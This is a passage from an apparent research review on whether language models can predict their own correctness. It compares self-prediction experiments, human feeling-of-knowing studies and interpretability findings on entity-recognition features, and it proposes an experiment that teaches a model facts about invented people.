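Research on other kinds of self-prediction gives mixed results too. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how an edit to a prompt would affect their behaviour. In one example, a model explaining a program misstated the range of numbers returned by the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, it made the error in only 1 of 30. A model that is good at this task should predict that this edit would change its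 response.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on 23,944 examples about itself and, separately, on 23,944 about the other model. On more than a thousand new cases for each target, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. All four trained predictors also matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversation but had no training on either model's record. Evidently, a predictor could work out much of what there was to predict from the conversation.

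Karvonen and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues (2026) had found a self-advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, in which the prompt contains a hint at an answer and the model predicts whether its answer would change if the hint were removed. Binder and colleagues had found no advantage in a similar experiment on hints and follow-up questions with GPT-4o and Llama.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure how to explain the difference. The effect may be fragile and depend on details of the models and the task. Or both predictors may first have to learn the target's general habits, which takes many examples when the range of behaviour is broad, and private information may become useful only after that. If so, a self-advantage should appear on the broader task as the training set grows. By the same reasoning, 10,000 training questions may be too few for a self-advantage to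 appear when predicting correctness on a wide mixture of subjects.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an advantage using another method. The researchers had models explain their answers and measured how much each explanation helped to predict the model's behaviour. They then replaced the explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation consistently helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The Gemma 3 models also had this advantage, although they write no reasoning before answering, so access to written reasoning cannot fully explain it. However, an explanation can reveal a model's habits without the model having examined them. If a model tends to prefer cautious options, its explanation will probably favour caution too, and a reader can use that to predict its next choice.

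### An advantage without self-knowledge

Together, the results on correctness do not rule out that a model is slightly better than an outside predictor at predicting its own correctness on factual questions. The model could have this advantage even if its predictions were not about itself.

Someone who knows a lot about geography but almost nothing about music might rate quiz questions about capital cities as easy for people in general and questions about opera as hard. Her ratings would match her own quiz results better than they would match the results of a neighbour who plays the violin, even though she never asked herself what she knows. The neighbour's ratings would likewise match the neighbour's own results better than hers. Comparing them in both directions therefore shows a self-advantage for each, although neither is the better judge overall.

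A language model's sense of difficulty likewise comes from the text it has read. Training on a record of the target's results should correct some of this bias, because it teaches each predictor where the target succeeds. But a few thousand examples cannot cover every composer, film and battle that a quiz might mention. For the rest, each predictor has to rely on what its own training made familiar, and the target's own sense of what is familiar will usually match its knowledge best. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, the target's hidden states still predicted much of its success. A model may therefore predict its success on a question about Lloyd Webber better than an outsider can because his name appeared often in its training text, whether or not it can retrieve the title of the musical.

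## Familiarity signals in people and in models

People can also mistake recognizing a name for knowing a fact about it. Psychologists have studied such mistakes through the feeling of knowing, a person's sense that they know an answer they cannot currently recall. Their experiments separate several possible sources of this feeling, and researchers have since found signals inside language models that resemble some of these sources.

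### Predicting what one will recognise

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested the accuracy of the feeling of knowing in two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. Participants first tried to recall the answer to a question. If they failed, they judged whether they would recognise it, then tried to pick it out from several alternatives. For a question about the planets, the alternatives might be Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter (an example from Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). Hart's participants predicted fairly well whether they would recognise an answer.

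Hart explained this accuracy by a memory monitor, a process that detects whether an answer is in memory even when retrieval fails. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the idea to a computer's file directory, which shows whether a file exists without anyone opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. It would also give them a strong form of privileged access, because it would detect the answer itself and not just signs of it.

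People could also make accurate predictions without a monitor that detects the answer, by inferring from cues that they probably know it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can make a question more familiar without teaching anyone the answer. If this strengthens the feeling of knowing, the feeling cannot come only from detecting the answer.

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) found that arithmetic problems with familiar parts raised people's first, quick feeling of knowing even when they had not learned the answer. For example, someone who has often worked out 18 × 23 and 37 × 41 might feel for a moment that they know 18 × 41. Reder had already found that people can judge whether they know an answer in considerably less time than they need to start saying it. Reder and Ritter conclude that this early feeling involves different processes from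 knowing the answer, rather than an early glimpse of it.

In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe separated the feeling of knowing from recall more fully. Participants learned pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word when shown the first. For some pairs, they had produced the second word themselves instead of reading it, which improved recall but didn't change the feeling of knowing. Half of the first words had also appeared in a separate task, where participants rated how pleasant words were. This raised the feeling of knowing without affecting recall.

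Familiarity with the question is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Schwartz and Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions and, after the first attempt at recall, showed them words from either the question or the answer. Both kinds of words raised the feeling of knowing.

### Whatever comes to mind

Koriat argues that the feeling of knowing comes from the search for the answer. Trying to recall something brings up fragments of the answer, associations and related names. On his account, the feeling is stronger when more of these come up and when they come up easily. People cannot directly detect which fragments are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

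To test this, Koriat chose a task that let him count the fragments. Thirty students each memorised 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, one at a time. They saw a string for one second, named the colours of printed words for 18 seconds, and then reported as many letters as they could remember. Each correct letter earned a point, but one wrong letter cancelled all the points for that string, which gave the students a reason to leave out letters they doubted. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of recognising the string, and tried to pick it out of eight.

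Earlier researchers had usually asked for the rating only when the participant's answer was wrong. Koriat asked for it every time, arguing that the earlier practice tells participants they made a mistake and assumes that people who answer correctly also know they are correct.

| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing (0–100) | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
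| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The ratings rose with the number of letters students reported, and they predicted recognition well. But wrong letters raised them too. Koriat compared groups of trials with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. The group with more wrong letters had the higher average rating in 19 of 20 comparisons, although it had the lower recognition rate in 15 of 19. On two trials, students reported four wrong letters and gave ratings that averaged 90. In both cases, the student had recalled the complete string from the previous trial.

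The ratings were still accurate overall because 88.8% of the letters the students reported were correct. The total number of letters had an average correlation of 0.83 with the number of correct letters and 0.00 with the number of wrong ones, so someone who counted letters would mostly have been counting correct ones. Koriat therefore sees the accuracy of the feeling as evidence about the quality of people's memory more than about their ability to monitor it.

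This explanation implies the feeling should mislead people when most of what comes to mind is wrong. Koriat had found this in a 1976 study where people matched pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unrelated languages. A stronger feeling of knowing went with better accuracy on items that people mostly got right, but with worse accuracy on items they mostly got wrong.

People are somewhat sensitive to whether a fragment is correct. When the students reported four letters, their average rating was 88.6 if all were right and 82.0 if some were wrong. Koriat thinks they rely partly on how easily the letters come to mind. In a second experiment, with 24 students and strings of five letters, accurate reports tended to start sooner than inaccurate ones. For the same number of letters, ratings were also higher after a quick start (43.1) than after a slow one (38.8). Speed could thus help people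 tell right answers from wrong ones without detecting the answer directly. Koriat cautions that memorising consonants is an artificial task and that most of his evidence is correlational.

He presents these results as evidence against privileged access to an internal monitor. They do not rule out privileged access in the broader sense, which is having information about one's own states that an outside predictor lacks. An observer who saw only the string FKDR could not tell how many of its letters a particular student would remember, but one who saw the letters the student reported could make much the same prediction as the student. An outsider can likewise learn about a language model from its sampled answers.

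The accounts disagree most when familiarity and knowledge come apart:

| Question | Direct monitor | Familiarity with the question | Ease and amount of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name, fact known | High | High | High |
| Famous name, fact not known | Low | High | High if other facts or a wrong answer come to mind |
| Obscure name, fact known | High | Low | High if the fact comes to mind |
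| Obscure name, fact not known | Low | Low | Low |

### Features for known and unknown names

In a language model, researchers can look for such signals in the hidden states. A single number in a hidden state seldom has a clear meaning, because models represent more concepts than they have numbers to assign to them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that separates this mixture. It describes each hidden state as the sum of a few directions taken from a large collection:

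f_i = max(0, w_i · h + b_i)

h ≈ c + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here h is the hidden state, d_i is the direction belonging to feature i, f_i is how active that feature is, and c is a constant. The network learns w_i, b_i, d_i and c from many hidden states. A common training penalty is

‖h − (c + Σ_i f_i d_i)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Unlike a probe, the network receives no labels such as "correct" and "wrong". Researchers work out afterwards what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

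Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that distinguish names a model recognises from names it does not, such as those of unfamiliar athletes and films. Steering the model with these features made it refuse questions about people and things it knew, and invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused to answer.

The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, which only continues text, but the features controlled refusal in the version fine-tuned for conversation. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. Training a model to predict its own correctness might likewise connect an existing familiarity signal to a new output.

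Ferrando and colleagues describe these features as detecting whether the model can recall facts about a name, and suggest that they may be a form of self-knowledge. But a model that recognises a name usually has some facts about it too, so a feature that separates well-known from unknown athletes could be responding to the familiar name or to the stored facts. Neither would establish whether the model has learned the particular fact needed to answer a question.

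### When refusal is the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers used a related tool with 30 million features, which approximates the computations in the model's layers. With it, they graphed which features influence which others for a given prompt. Because the graphs describe an approximation, the researchers treated them as hypotheses and tested them by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

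One example involves Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". A guess is reasonable here because the sentence has to continue with some sport. When the model was asked in a conversation format which sport he plays, its reply was an apology that it could not find a definitive record of him.

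The graph for the apology suggests that the model refuses by default. Features that respond to the conversation format activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. A second group, for unfamiliar names, activates them further. The words of the name and a general feature for first names activate this second group, so the model seems to treat a name as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.

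When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate features for known people and known answers. These in turn suppress the features for unfamiliar names and for being unable to answer, and the model replies "Basketball".

Interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and say their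 method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

### A recognised name and a missing fact

The mechanism failed when a name was familiar to the model but the model lacked the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It answered that it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors.

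Some of the known-person and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. Recognizing his name seems to have turned off the model's default refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title.

A monitor that detected the missing fact should have kept the refusal in place. We would expect this failure if the model relied on the familiarity of the name. The failure also fits Koriat's account, because the model had associations with Karpathy, such as his field and a famous paper in that field, that could have made an answer seem available. The features were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan, so their strength may still partly indicate how much the model knows. A model trained to predict its own correctness could in principle use that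 difference.

Lindsey (2026), discussing earlier research in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, writes that the mechanism for recognising a known person or thing appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. In his view, a model can therefore answer questions about its own knowledge without introspecting on the states it uses to recall an answer.

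This separation is probably incomplete. In the Jordan example, the two paths have a common source, because features for Jordan both support the answer "basketball" and activate the features that suppress refusal. Ferrando and colleagues also found that steering with their recognition features disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, so recognition can influence retrieval. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. But the Karpathy example suggests that the model can stop refusing without having retrieved the fact it needs.

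The mechanism is structured like Hart's monitor, because it can assess a question without first retrieving the answer. But it detects something closer to what Reder and Ritter found, since a familiar part of the question can activate it. In Koriat's comparison, the directory seems to list people, but not reliably what the model has learned about them.

The default refusal also responds to things other than familiarity. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that an "I don't know" feature became more active when a model played a child, although the model normally knew the answer. A feature for hard problems also affected an "unknown answer" feature. These signals can evidently depend on the character the model is playing and how difficult the task seems, even when what the model has learned stays the same.

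Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge or only a plausible guess based on the names in a question. They also conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated mechanisms, so their findings about a small model from 2024 may not hold for later, larger ones.

### How much of self-prediction familiarity explains

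Both studies concern whether a model answers or refuses, and don't trace how it produces a numerical self-prediction such as "85%". A model trained to make such predictions might use the same familiarity features, since they are available before it answers and are related to whether the answer is correct, but that needs separate evidence.

Some of this evidence comes from probes on hidden states. According to Ashuach and colleagues, Seo and colleagues (2025) showed that much of these probes' reported accuracy comes from superficial patterns in the questions. For instance, a probe might learn that questions of a certain form tend to have easy answers. It could then predict success without detecting whether the model has retrieved anything, and someone who sees only the questions could use the same pattern.

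Chi and colleagues (2025) and Ashuach and colleagues describe a different problem. When a model invents an answer because it has retrieved incorrect knowledge, its hidden states look just like those behind a correct answer. Chi and colleagues argue that probes therefore mainly detect whether the model is retrieving knowledge, not whether that knowledge is correct. Much the same happened with the two students who recalled the string from the previous trial. They had retrieved a real memory, and the fact that it was the wrong one did not lower their ratings.

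If so, a probe could use familiarity and retrieval activity to identify many questions about unknown names, for which the model retrieves little, but it could not recognise confident mistakes about known ones. The small self-advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions could come from a model's own pattern of familiarity, so it does not settle the matter.

Koriat's explanation for why such a signal works in people may also apply less well to language models. His students could leave letters out, and nearly nine in ten of the letters they reported were correct. A language model can always produce some continuation, as "Pickleball" shows, so the fact that it produces an answer is little evidence that the answer is correct. The strength of the leading answer could be more informative, but only if the model's strong associations are usually correct. On questions built around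 common misconceptions, the signal would probably reverse, as Koriat found with misleading translations.

### Confidence in famous and obscure subjects

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (May 2026) gives the most direct comparison of fame with knowledge of the particular fact. Models typically rated their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. The study's key finding on confidence is that, among the obscure subjects alone, confidence had almost no correlation with Wikipedia page views (−0.005) and a weak correlation with having answered the question correctly beforehand (0.134). If the models had known half of those facts and their ratings had followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.134 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58.

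The study's design makes part of this pattern hard to interpret. It drew on PopQA, a collection of factual questions about subjects of varying fame, but used only the 100 with the most page views and the 100 with the fewest. Without the questions in between, a gradual rise in confidence would look like a step. Page views among the obscure subjects may also have varied too little to affect confidence.

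The ratings also differ from P(IK) because the models gave them after seeing a document with a wrong answer and reasoning step by step. Doubts from the document might have lowered a rating, and facts the model wrote out in its reasoning might have increased it. In the 5-versus-3 pattern, familiarity could therefore have affected how the models weighed the document as well as how they judged their own knowledge.

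Another problem is that the correlation of −0.005 seems to include ratings from a condition in which the models had to answer from the document alone. Their confidence in that condition was about the document, not about what they knew. With a correlation that small, the reported p-value of 0.81 would require about 2,300 ratings, but the other two conditions, with 100 questions and eight models each, could supply at most 1,600 for obscure subjects. If the document-only ratings also went into the correlation with earlier knowledge, they probably weakened it, and 0.134 may understate how well confidence followed knowledge of the fact.

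The study also compares individual models. GPT-4o's confidence had a correlation of 0.312 with fame and 0.211 with having known the answer, whereas for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the two figures were almost equal, at 0.384 and 0.387. These figures don't establish that Claude's confidence depended more on what it knew, because they combine famous and obscure subjects, and models generally know more about famous ones. Confidence based on fame alone would therefore also correlate with knowledge, and the gap between the two correlations would be smaller for a model whose knowledge followed fame more closely.

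A single independent researcher wrote the paper, and several of its references list authors only as "Others", so its exact numbers may be unreliable. The large difference between famous and obscure subjects is still credible because it agrees with the failure that Lindsey and colleagues traced inside a different model. The weak relation with item knowledge is a much less secure estimate of how well a model can predict its own correctness, especially after training to do so. Park and colleagues consider familiar cues a possible explanation for their own models' improvement and use fictional facts to test that explanation.

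Asking several questions about the same person also holds fame constant. A model might know Karpathy's field but not the title of a paper he wrote, even though his name is equally familiar in both questions. If its self-predictions still distinguish the facts it knows from those it does not, name recognition cannot be the reason. Question difficulty could still explain the result, since a person's field is usually better known than the titles of their papers. Comparing models that know different facts about the same person would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of knowing the particular fact.

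### Private, but about the name

No one can tell from the text of a question how active a model's known-person features are, and the fame of a name is only a rough guide. Suppose one model was trained on many reports about a local runner who rarely appears in other models' training text. Her name could activate the known-person features in that model alone. If that model used those features to predict its own correctness, its prediction would be better than an outsider's and would rest on privileged access.

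That information would be about the runner's name. If the reports gave her best time but never mentioned her first coach, the same features could be active for questions about either and raise the model's predicted chance of answering correctly on both.

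## Changing what the model knows and seeing whether the prediction follows

Suppose the model that recognises the runner's name then learns who her first coach was. The question and the familiarity of her name stay the same, so the model's predicted chance of answering correctly should rise only if that prediction tracks what the model knows.

Researchers can change what a model knows either by putting information in the prompt, where anyone can read it, or by altering the model's weights, in which case the change is not visible in the prompt.

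### Putting the answer in the prompt

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia paragraph about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before a question about a rodeo hall of fame founded in 2013. The largest model's predicted probability that it knew the answer, P(IK), rose from 18% to 78%. They had trained the predictor only on questions without added material, so it had seen no examples of articles helping. Across trivia questions, adding the relevant article also raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. Correct hints for math word problems raised P(IK) too, and irrelevant hints lowered it.

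The predictor therefore does more than assign each question a fixed difficulty. But a quizmaster would also become more confident that the model could answer after seeing the paragraph about Idaho, and would not after seeing a hint from another problem. An outsider can see the text that changed the prediction, so the change cannot show that the model has information about itself that an outsider lacks.

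The prediction can also depend on whether a text is on topic, regardless of whether it helps. Fu and colleagues put short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, after removing any text that contained the correct answer. They used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, trained to predict whether it can answer a question, and recorded its predicted chance of success.

| Text before the question | Average prediction | Answered correctly |
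|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 18% | 42.4% |
| Related words | 67% | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 30% | 43.6% |
| Related sentences, correct | 68% | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 77% | 39.7% |

Unrelated words cut the model's prediction of its own correctness by more than 40 points, although accuracy rose slightly. Incorrect sentences on the right topic produced the highest predictions and the lowest accuracy. Comparing only correct sentences against unrelated words would have made the prediction seem to follow what the model could answer.

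### Changing behaviour through the weights

Binder and colleagues used the second way to test how models predict their own behaviour. They took a model they had already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on prompts paired with another model's replies. These examples included no self-predictions. The fine-tuning also changed the model's behaviour on other kinds of prompt, and the researchers asked it to predict its behaviour on those.

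Binder and colleagues report that the model continued to predict itself well after further training changed its behaviour. If it had only memorised facts about itself during the first training, its predictions should have kept describing its old behaviour. The researchers call the result indirect evidence of introspection, since another model trained on the same examples would probably not have changed in the same way on prompts it had never seen.

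Some of the agreement could come from a general tendency. For example, a model fine-tuned on replies that favour long-term options may become more likely to say "long-term" whenever the subject comes up, including when asked about its own choices. Such a tendency is unlikely to explain correct predictions about the second letter of a reply.

But the test changes what the model does, and a model can predict its new behavior without tracking what it knows. If it simulates its new answer, it can predict the second letter without registering whether the answer is right.

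### Teaching fictional facts

Park and colleagues directly changed what a model knew to test whether their training method, ESMA, had taught models to use familiar cues. They used FictionalQA, a collection of questions and answers about invented events, which was released in June 2025. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on half of the question-answer pairs, then applied ESMA using only real trivia, so the model never practised judging whether it knew the fictional answers.

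| Stage | Fictional questions answered correctly | "Yes" and "No" replies matching correctness | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 76.18% | 0.23 |
| After learning fictional answers | 51.64% | 53.92% | 0.20 |
| After ESMA on real trivia | 51.09% | 48.97% | 0.65 |

Learning the answers raised accuracy by 50 percentage points but did not improve the model's judgement of which ones it knew. After ESMA, d′, a measure of that judgement, rose to 0.65. Park and colleagues conclude that ESMA links a model's self-reports to newly acquired knowledge and that familiar cues cannot explain the improvement.

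The other figures in the table make this conclusion doubtful. After ESMA, the model answered 48.91% of the questions wrongly, so always replying "No" would have matched its correctness 48.91% of the time. It actually scored 48.97%. If every reply counted as either "Yes" or "No", this score and a d′ of 0.65 are compatible only if the model replied "Yes" to fewer than one question in a thousand. In a set of 10,000 questions, that would be about seven "Yes" replies, at most one of them for a question it got wrong. One more "Yes" to a question it got wrong would lower d′ to about 0.4.

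The model had learned about half of the answers and still replied "No" to almost every question about them. We would expect this if ESMA had taught it to say "No" when the names in a question are unfamiliar. The model could still have given "Yes" a higher probability for the answers it had learned. An AUROC for the fictional questions would show whether it did, but Park and colleagues report one only for trivia.

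Even a d′ based on many "Yes" replies could have arisen because the model recognised the questions in the taught half. It had seen those questions during training, with their exact wording, and had not seen the others. The events were fictional so that earlier training could not have made them familiar, but the teaching itself made the taught half familiar. The researchers could have controlled for this by showing the model the other questions equally often without their answers, but they don't describe doing so.

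### Judgements after a knowledge update

Fu and colleagues taught models real facts and tested whether the models' judgements of what they could answer changed to match. In a first experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on factual questions raised accuracy in all seven models. But when asked whether they could answer a question, six of the seven became worse at distinguishing the questions they got right from those they got wrong. The largest fall in AUROC was from 0.739 to 0.519, close to the chance level of 0.5.

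AUROC can fall even when a model's predictions rise. Raising every prediction by the same amount would leave their ranking unchanged, and once a model has learned most of the answers, the few it still gets wrong may be harder to tell apart from the rest. It is more informative to compare how often a model predicts that it can answer questions it has been taught with how often it does so for other questions.

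Their main experiment allows this comparison. They taught a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights the answers to 5,000 trivia questions and kept 1,000 others for testing. To limit the side effects, they had the model write its own replies, replaced only the wrong answers in them, and trained it on only the answer words. The table gives the model's accuracy and the share of questions it judged it could answer. That share is calculated here from the error rates they report.

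| Stage | Taught questions: accuracy | Taught questions: judged answerable | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: judged answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 68.0% | 81% | 67.2% | 81% |
| After teaching | 96.6% | 68% | 67.9% | 68% |
| After training the judgement | 96.7% | 79% | 69.9% | 71% |

After teaching, the model could answer nearly all of the taught questions, but it judged fewer of them answerable than before. The share it judged answerable fell just as much for the untaught questions, where accuracy had hardly changed. Apparently the fine-tuning made the model more inclined to say "No" in general, and learning a particular answer had no visible effect on its judgement. The judgements were yes-or-no, so a small rise in the underlying probabilities could have gone unnoticed.

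Fu and colleagues then trained the judgement separately. They had saved the model at several points during the teaching, when it knew different numbers of answers, and they trained one judgement component to predict success at all of these points. The same question could therefore be labelled "No" early on and "Yes" later. Afterwards, the model judged 79% of the taught questions answerable and 71% of the others. This difference is in the right direction but much smaller than the difference in accuracy. It is also weak evidence of tracking, because the training labels included the model's results on the taught questions. A predictor could produce the same difference by learning only that questions from this set usually end in success, and an outsider with the same labels could learn that too.

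A trained judgement may also become outdated. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model three batches of facts in turn and tested it after each batch on the same 1,000 other questions. When they trained a judgement component after the first batch and then left it unchanged, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 by the third. The share of the model's wrongly answered questions that it classified as answerable rose from 46% to 75%. When the researchers retrained the component after each batch, its AUROC stayed at about 0.80.

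The model may recall facts and judge its own knowledge in different layers, which could explain why the judgement does not simply follow a change in what it knows. Fu and colleagues corrupted the subject of a question, restored the model's hidden states one layer at a time, and checked which layers brought back its original yes-or-no judgement. Restoration worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier researchers had located stored facts about one third of the way through. Training on facts mainly changed the early and middle layers, while training on the judgement mainly changed the late ones. This fits Lindsey's view that recognising a name and retrieving facts about it are largely separate processes. But one would also expect a model to prepare a "Yes" or "No" to any question in its late layers, so their importance does not establish a separate system for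 judging knowledge.

### Edited and removed facts

Fine-tuning on thousands of questions changes much more than the facts in them. Knowledge editing is meant to rewrite particular facts in the weights and leave everything else alone. Fu and colleagues used an editing method called MEMIT to insert 200 facts into a model at once. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64.0%, while the AUROC of the model's judgement fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

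That fall means little because the model answered only about seven of the 200 questions correctly before the edit, too few for a reliable AUROC. The AUROC after the edit, 0.553, is more informative because it compares about 128 correct answers with 72 wrong ones. It is not clearly better than chance, so the model's predictions barely distinguished the edits that had worked from those that had not. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since the AUROC on 1,000 unrelated trivia questions fell only from 0.726 to 0.709. The comparison does not show whether the average prediction for the 200 questions rose after the edit, which would be the most useful result.

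All these experiments add knowledge. A limited search turned up no study that removes a fact from a model's weights and then asks the model whether it knows that fact.

### Four groups of invented people

A better test would vary how familiar a name is separately from whether the model knows a fact about the person. For example, researchers could invent 400 people, assign each a random birthplace, and divide them into four groups of 100. The model would then learn about them from short invented texts. Each name would appear 500 times in two of the groups and 20 times in the other two. For one frequent group and one rare group, 20 of the sentences naming each person would give their birthplace. For the other two groups, those 20 sentences would give the person's school instead, so that teaching the birthplace would not change how often a name appears.

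The researchers would train the model to predict its correctness using only real questions, then ask it how likely it is to know where each invented person was born. The values below are hypothetical and illustrate what each account predicts.

| Name | Birthplace | Familiarity alone | Tracking knowledge | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often seen | Taught | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Often seen | Not taught | 80% | 20% | 50% |
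| Rarely seen | Taught | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Rarely seen | Not taught | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first and last rows don't distinguish between the accounts, because familiarity and knowledge go together there, as they usually do for real people. Each of the two middle rows has one without the other. A model that relies on familiarity would be overconfident in its answers about familiar people whose birthplaces it was never taught and underconfident about rarely mentioned people whose birthplaces it was taught, while a model that tracks its knowledge would make neither error.

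The answer need not be all or nothing. With F and R for names that appear frequently and rarely, and T and N for birthplaces that are taught and not taught, the effects of knowledge and familiarity on the average prediction are

effect of knowledge = ½ · [(FT − FN) + (RT − RN)]

effect of familiarity = ½ · [(FT − RT) + (FN − RN)]

In the table, familiarity alone gives effects of 0 and 60 percentage points, tracking gives 60 and 0, and the mixture gives 30 and 30.

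The researchers could also train a second copy of the model with the taught and untaught groups swapped, so that for every person, one copy would have learned the birthplace and the other would not. Both copies would get the same question and would have seen the name equally often, so an outsider who has only the question would have to make the same prediction for both. If each copy predicted a higher chance of being correct on the birthplaces it had learned, the difference would have to come from its weights. An outsider who had read the training texts could tell the copies apart by checking which birthplaces each copy's texts mention, so a positive result would establish privileged access only relative to outsiders without those texts.

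### How such a test can mislead

Matching how often each name appears does not remove every kind of familiarity. If the model learns "Where was Ilse Varga born?" with its answer, it will recognise the question, as the model trained on FictionalQA may have done. The texts should therefore state the birthplace in varied sentences and never as a question. Even then, the name and the word "born" will appear together only in the taught groups. The untaught groups could balance this with sentences such as "Varga was born in a small town".

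The researchers would also need to check that the model had learned the birthplaces equally well for familiar and unfamiliar names. Twenty sentences may be enough to teach a birthplace when the name appears nowhere else, but may not be enough when there are 480 other sentences about the same person. Lower predictions for the group the model had learned less well would then be correct.

A high prediction for a familiar person whose birthplace the model was never taught is also ambiguous. If many of the texts mention that Varga worked in Lisbon, the model may answer "Lisbon" every time and predict success because it produces that answer so readily. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. Their trained model's average predicted chance of success was 41% when the answers were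 scattered and 81% when at least 80% of them were the same wrong answer. Such a model's predictions may depend on how strongly it favors an answer. Teaching would usually make it favor the right answer more strongly, but that is not the same as the model registering that it had learned the right answer.

If the prediction fails to follow the new knowledge, the cause may be damage from the intervention. In a comparison by Fu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 trivia questions raised accuracy on those questions from 68.5% to 99.2%, but lowered it from 60.3% to 45.2% on other trivia and from 79.8% to 36.8% on school math problems. An intervention this destructive could also harm the model's ability to predict its own correctness. Training can also erase the new knowledge before the predictions change. When Park and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model that had learned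 the fictional answers, it forgot nearly all of them before its self-predictions measurably improved, so they could no longer test whether the predictions followed that knowledge. Researchers therefore need to check at every stage both whether the model retains the taught facts and how well it predicts its correctness on untouched questions.

Removing facts carries the same risk. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compares methods for removing chosen facts from a model. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the correct answers less likely. When it was used to remove 40 facts, the model's replies no longer shared any words with the correct answers, either for those facts or for the ones it was supposed to keep. If such a model predicted a low chance of answering a question correctly, that would be little evidence of whether it had detected the loss of a particular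 fact.

Unlearning may also suppress an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. A model may stop naming Varga's birthplace but still choose it from a list or use it to work out which country she came from. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) therefore includes related knowledge in its evaluation of unlearning. A self-prediction that stayed high after suppression would be wrong about the coming answer but might be right that the fact is still stored. If researchers suppressed the answer by training the model to reply "I don't know", a low self-prediction might only repeat that reply. Comparing two copies that learned different birthplaces avoids this problem, because the copy without a given fact never learned it.

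## Whether the prediction represents the model's own state

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with the invented people, and each copy of the model predicted a higher chance of success on the birthplaces it had learned. The model would have information about itself that a reader of the question lacks. Singh and colleagues would not yet call this introspection in the strong sense. They also require the report to come from a state that represents something about the model's first-order state. Besides representing that the musical was *Sunset Boulevard*, the model would have to represent that it knows this, or that it is only guessing.

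### Reading a state without representing it

Reading hidden states is not enough to meet this condition. The film-review classifier reads them too, but it reports the tone of the review. Self-prediction produces a report about the model, but that is not enough either, because Singh and colleagues describe a rule that makes true statements about a model without representing anything about it. Suppose that tampering with a model's activations, the numbers in its hidden states, makes one of the vectors unusually long. A rule could then print "my activations were altered" whenever the length passes a threshold. The statement would be reliable, and the tampering would cause it, but the rule only compares a number with a limit, and the same comparison could trigger any other output.

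They contrast this with what programmers call reflection. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. The second condition requires a model to represent its states in roughly this way.

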